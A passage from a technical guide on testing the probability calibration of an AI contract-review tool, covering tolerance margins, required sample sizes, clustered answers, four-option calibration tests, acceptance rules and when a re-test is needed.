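| 0.80 | −1.0 | −3.7 to +1.7 | Yes |
| 0.95 | −2.0 | −3.6 to −0.4 | Yes |

Z showed that the tool isn't perfectly calibrated, but it passes because its overconfidence is too small to matter for this use. At 0.50 the interval would run from −7.7 to +1.7 and the tool would fail, but the company doesn't act on answers at that level. No Bonferroni correction is necessary because the tool must pass at every level, so a lucky pass at one level isn't enough.

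The developer has to choose the margin before she sees the table. Otherwise, she could always find one that the tool meets.

This test needs slightly more answers than the search for a 5-point error. A perfectly calibrated tool passes at 0.80 with 80% probability if there are

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.16 / 0.05² ≈ 548

answers at that level. If the true frequency is 78%, a tool with 600 answers passes only slightly more than half the time, although its error is well within the margin. The developer would need about 1,200 answers to give such a tool an 80% chance. The chance of passing at all four levels is lower still.

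Valentin's tolerance rule keeps the original burden of proof, rejecting a tool only when the data show an error beyond the tolerance. With 20 answers at 0.80 and a tolerance of 5 points, it accepts a tool even if only 11 outcomes (55%) are "yes". The rule is useful for detecting problems in a tool already in service, but it isn't enough to show that a new tool is good enough.

Valentin also describes one-sided tests, which reject overconfidence but allow excess caution. The contract company could use one if it was willing to accept unnecessary checks by lawyers. The test would require only that the lower limit at 0.80 be above −5 points and the upper limit at 0.20 be below +5.

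The developer can use the confidence bands of Dimitriadis and colleagues to get a guarantee over the whole range of probabilities instead of a few levels. The bands assume only that higher probabilities go with higher true frequencies, but they need a larger sample, at least 5,000 answers, to be usefully narrow.

### Questions that share an outcome

The calculations so far treat each answer as separate evidence, but contracts often share a template. If five contracts contain the same renewal clause and the tool misreads it, one mistake appears five times. Forecasts have the same problem when several questions depend on one election.

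The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of answers per cluster (here, per template) and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, after subtracting the tool's probabilities. If ρ is 0, nothing changes. If ρ is 1, each cluster counts as one answer.

Suppose the answers at each level come in clusters of five and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 600 answers at 0.80 carry as much information as 333 independent answers. All intervals become √1.8 = 1.34 times as wide. The interval at 0.80 is then −4.7 to +2.7, which still passes. The interval at 0.20 is −2.8 to +5.2, which fails, so the tool no longer passes. Z falls to about 2.5 / 1.34 = 1.9, so the evidence of overconfidence is no longer significant.

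Clusters of different sizes can reduce the effective sample size more than equal ones. In that case, m is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of answers. For example, if 20 of 40 forecasts depend on the same election with ρ = 1, and the other 20 are independent, then m is (400 + 20) / 40 = 10.5. The 40 forecasts are then equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. Giving each election forecast a weight of 1/20 raises the effective sample size to 21.

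When ρ is unknown, as it often is, the developer can bootstrap whole clusters by repeatedly drawing a set of templates at random, with all their answers, and computing the gaps for each set. This needs dozens of clusters, because with only a few the interval is unreliable and no formula can make up for the lack of variety in the templates.

### Extending the test to four options

The company now wants the tool to answer "Who may end this contract early?" with four options: only the buyer, only the supplier, both or neither.

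The simplest extension tests the top answer alone. The developer takes the probability of the tool's favourite option, records whether that option was right, and runs the same test as before. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls this the most common form of calibration for several classes. It can miss errors in the other options. Suppose the tool gives the same four probabilities on 500 questions:

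| Option | Probability | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer | 0.70 | 350 | 350 |
| Both | 0.20 | 100 | 85 |
| Only the supplier | 0.05 | 25 | 25 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 25 | 40 |

The top answer is right exactly 70% of the time, so the tool passes with no error at all. A chi-square test on all four options gives

(85 − 100)²/100 + (40 − 25)²/25 = 11.25,

above the limit of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom. The tool underestimates the chance that neither side can leave. If the company sends a contract to a lawyer whenever "neither" has a probability of at least 6%, the tool will miss contracts that it should have flagged.

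Real tools rarely repeat the same four probabilities. Even if the developer rounds each to the nearest tenth, 286 combinations sum to one. With 3,000 questions, that leaves about ten questions per combination, far too few to test the complete set of probabilities.

A practical compromise is to treat each option as its own yes/no question, such as "Is the answer 'neither'?", and repeat the test for each. Lane calls this class-wise calibration. It prevents an error in one option from cancelling an error in another, though a tool can pass and still get some combinations wrong. The test also needs enough questions for the rarer options. By the earlier formula, detecting that an option with a stated probability of 5% is right 8% of the time takes 477 answers with stated probabilities near 5%.

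If the options change from question to question, the developer can test the largest probability, the second largest and so on, because testing "option D" on its own makes no sense. Sun and colleagues extend ECE in this way to any number of top options. In either case, each question's four outcomes are linked because only one option can be right, so she should count them as one cluster and bootstrap whole questions.

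### Deciding

The developer applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| More than 2% of questions fail, or some answers aren't live | Repair the tool and repeat the run |
| The Brier score is no better than that of the best constant answer | Reject: the probabilities are of no use for separating cases |
| At some level that matters, the whole interval is outside the margin | Reject, recalibrate and test on new questions |
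| At some level that matters, the interval crosses the edge of the margin | Undecided: keep the lawyers' checks and collect more answers |
| At every level that matters, the interval is within the margin | Accept for this use, and report any pattern found by the other tests |

The contract tool is accepted if its questions are independent, but the result is undecided if they come in the clusters described above. The developer shouldn't then add answers a few at a time until the interval fits, because each new check gives the tool another opportunity to pass by chance. She can instead choose the size of a second batch in advance and judge the tool on that batch alone.

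She also needs new test questions if she changes a rejected tool in response to the results. A tool at the edge of the margin has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

### When to test again

The acceptance covers only the frozen tool and the kind of question in the test. These changes call for a new one:

| Change | Examples | What to repeat |
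|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version, or an alias that now points to another model | Recalibration and test |
| Prompt | New wording, chat template, system prompt or parser | Recalibration and test |
| Host | Another host, gateway route or numerical precision | Test first; recalibrate if it fails |
| Provider settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output format or access to logprobs | Test first; recalibrate if it fails. A new elicitation method always needs both |
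| Question type | A new subject, language or source, or a different share of "yes" answers | Recalibration and test, on new questions |

Small edits to the prompt belong on this list. In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing the text before an answer moved the ECE gap between token and stated probabilities far more than changing the ECE estimator, which moved it by only 0.005 to 0.027. A developer who has time for only one should therefore retest after prompt changes rather than refine her ECE formula.

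A change in the share of "yes" answers is easy to overlook because nothing in the software changes. In the test, 47.5% of the correct answers were "yes". Suppose the company buys a competitor for whose contracts the share is only 20%, but contracts with a given clause look the same as before. The odds of "yes" before reading a contract fall from 0.90 to 0.25, and the odds after reading it fall by the same factor. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4, which fall to about 1.1, so when the tool reports 0.80, the correct answer is now "yes" only about 52% of the time.

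After a change of host or settings, the developer can reuse the old test questions if she hasn't used them to adjust the tool. The lawyers have already labelled them, so she pays only for the calls. If no probability moves by more than 0.008, the gap in each of the original groups changes by at most 0.8 points. In the independent case, every interval was at least 0.8 points inside the margin, so the decision would stand. If any probability moves by more than that, she has to recompute the intervals.
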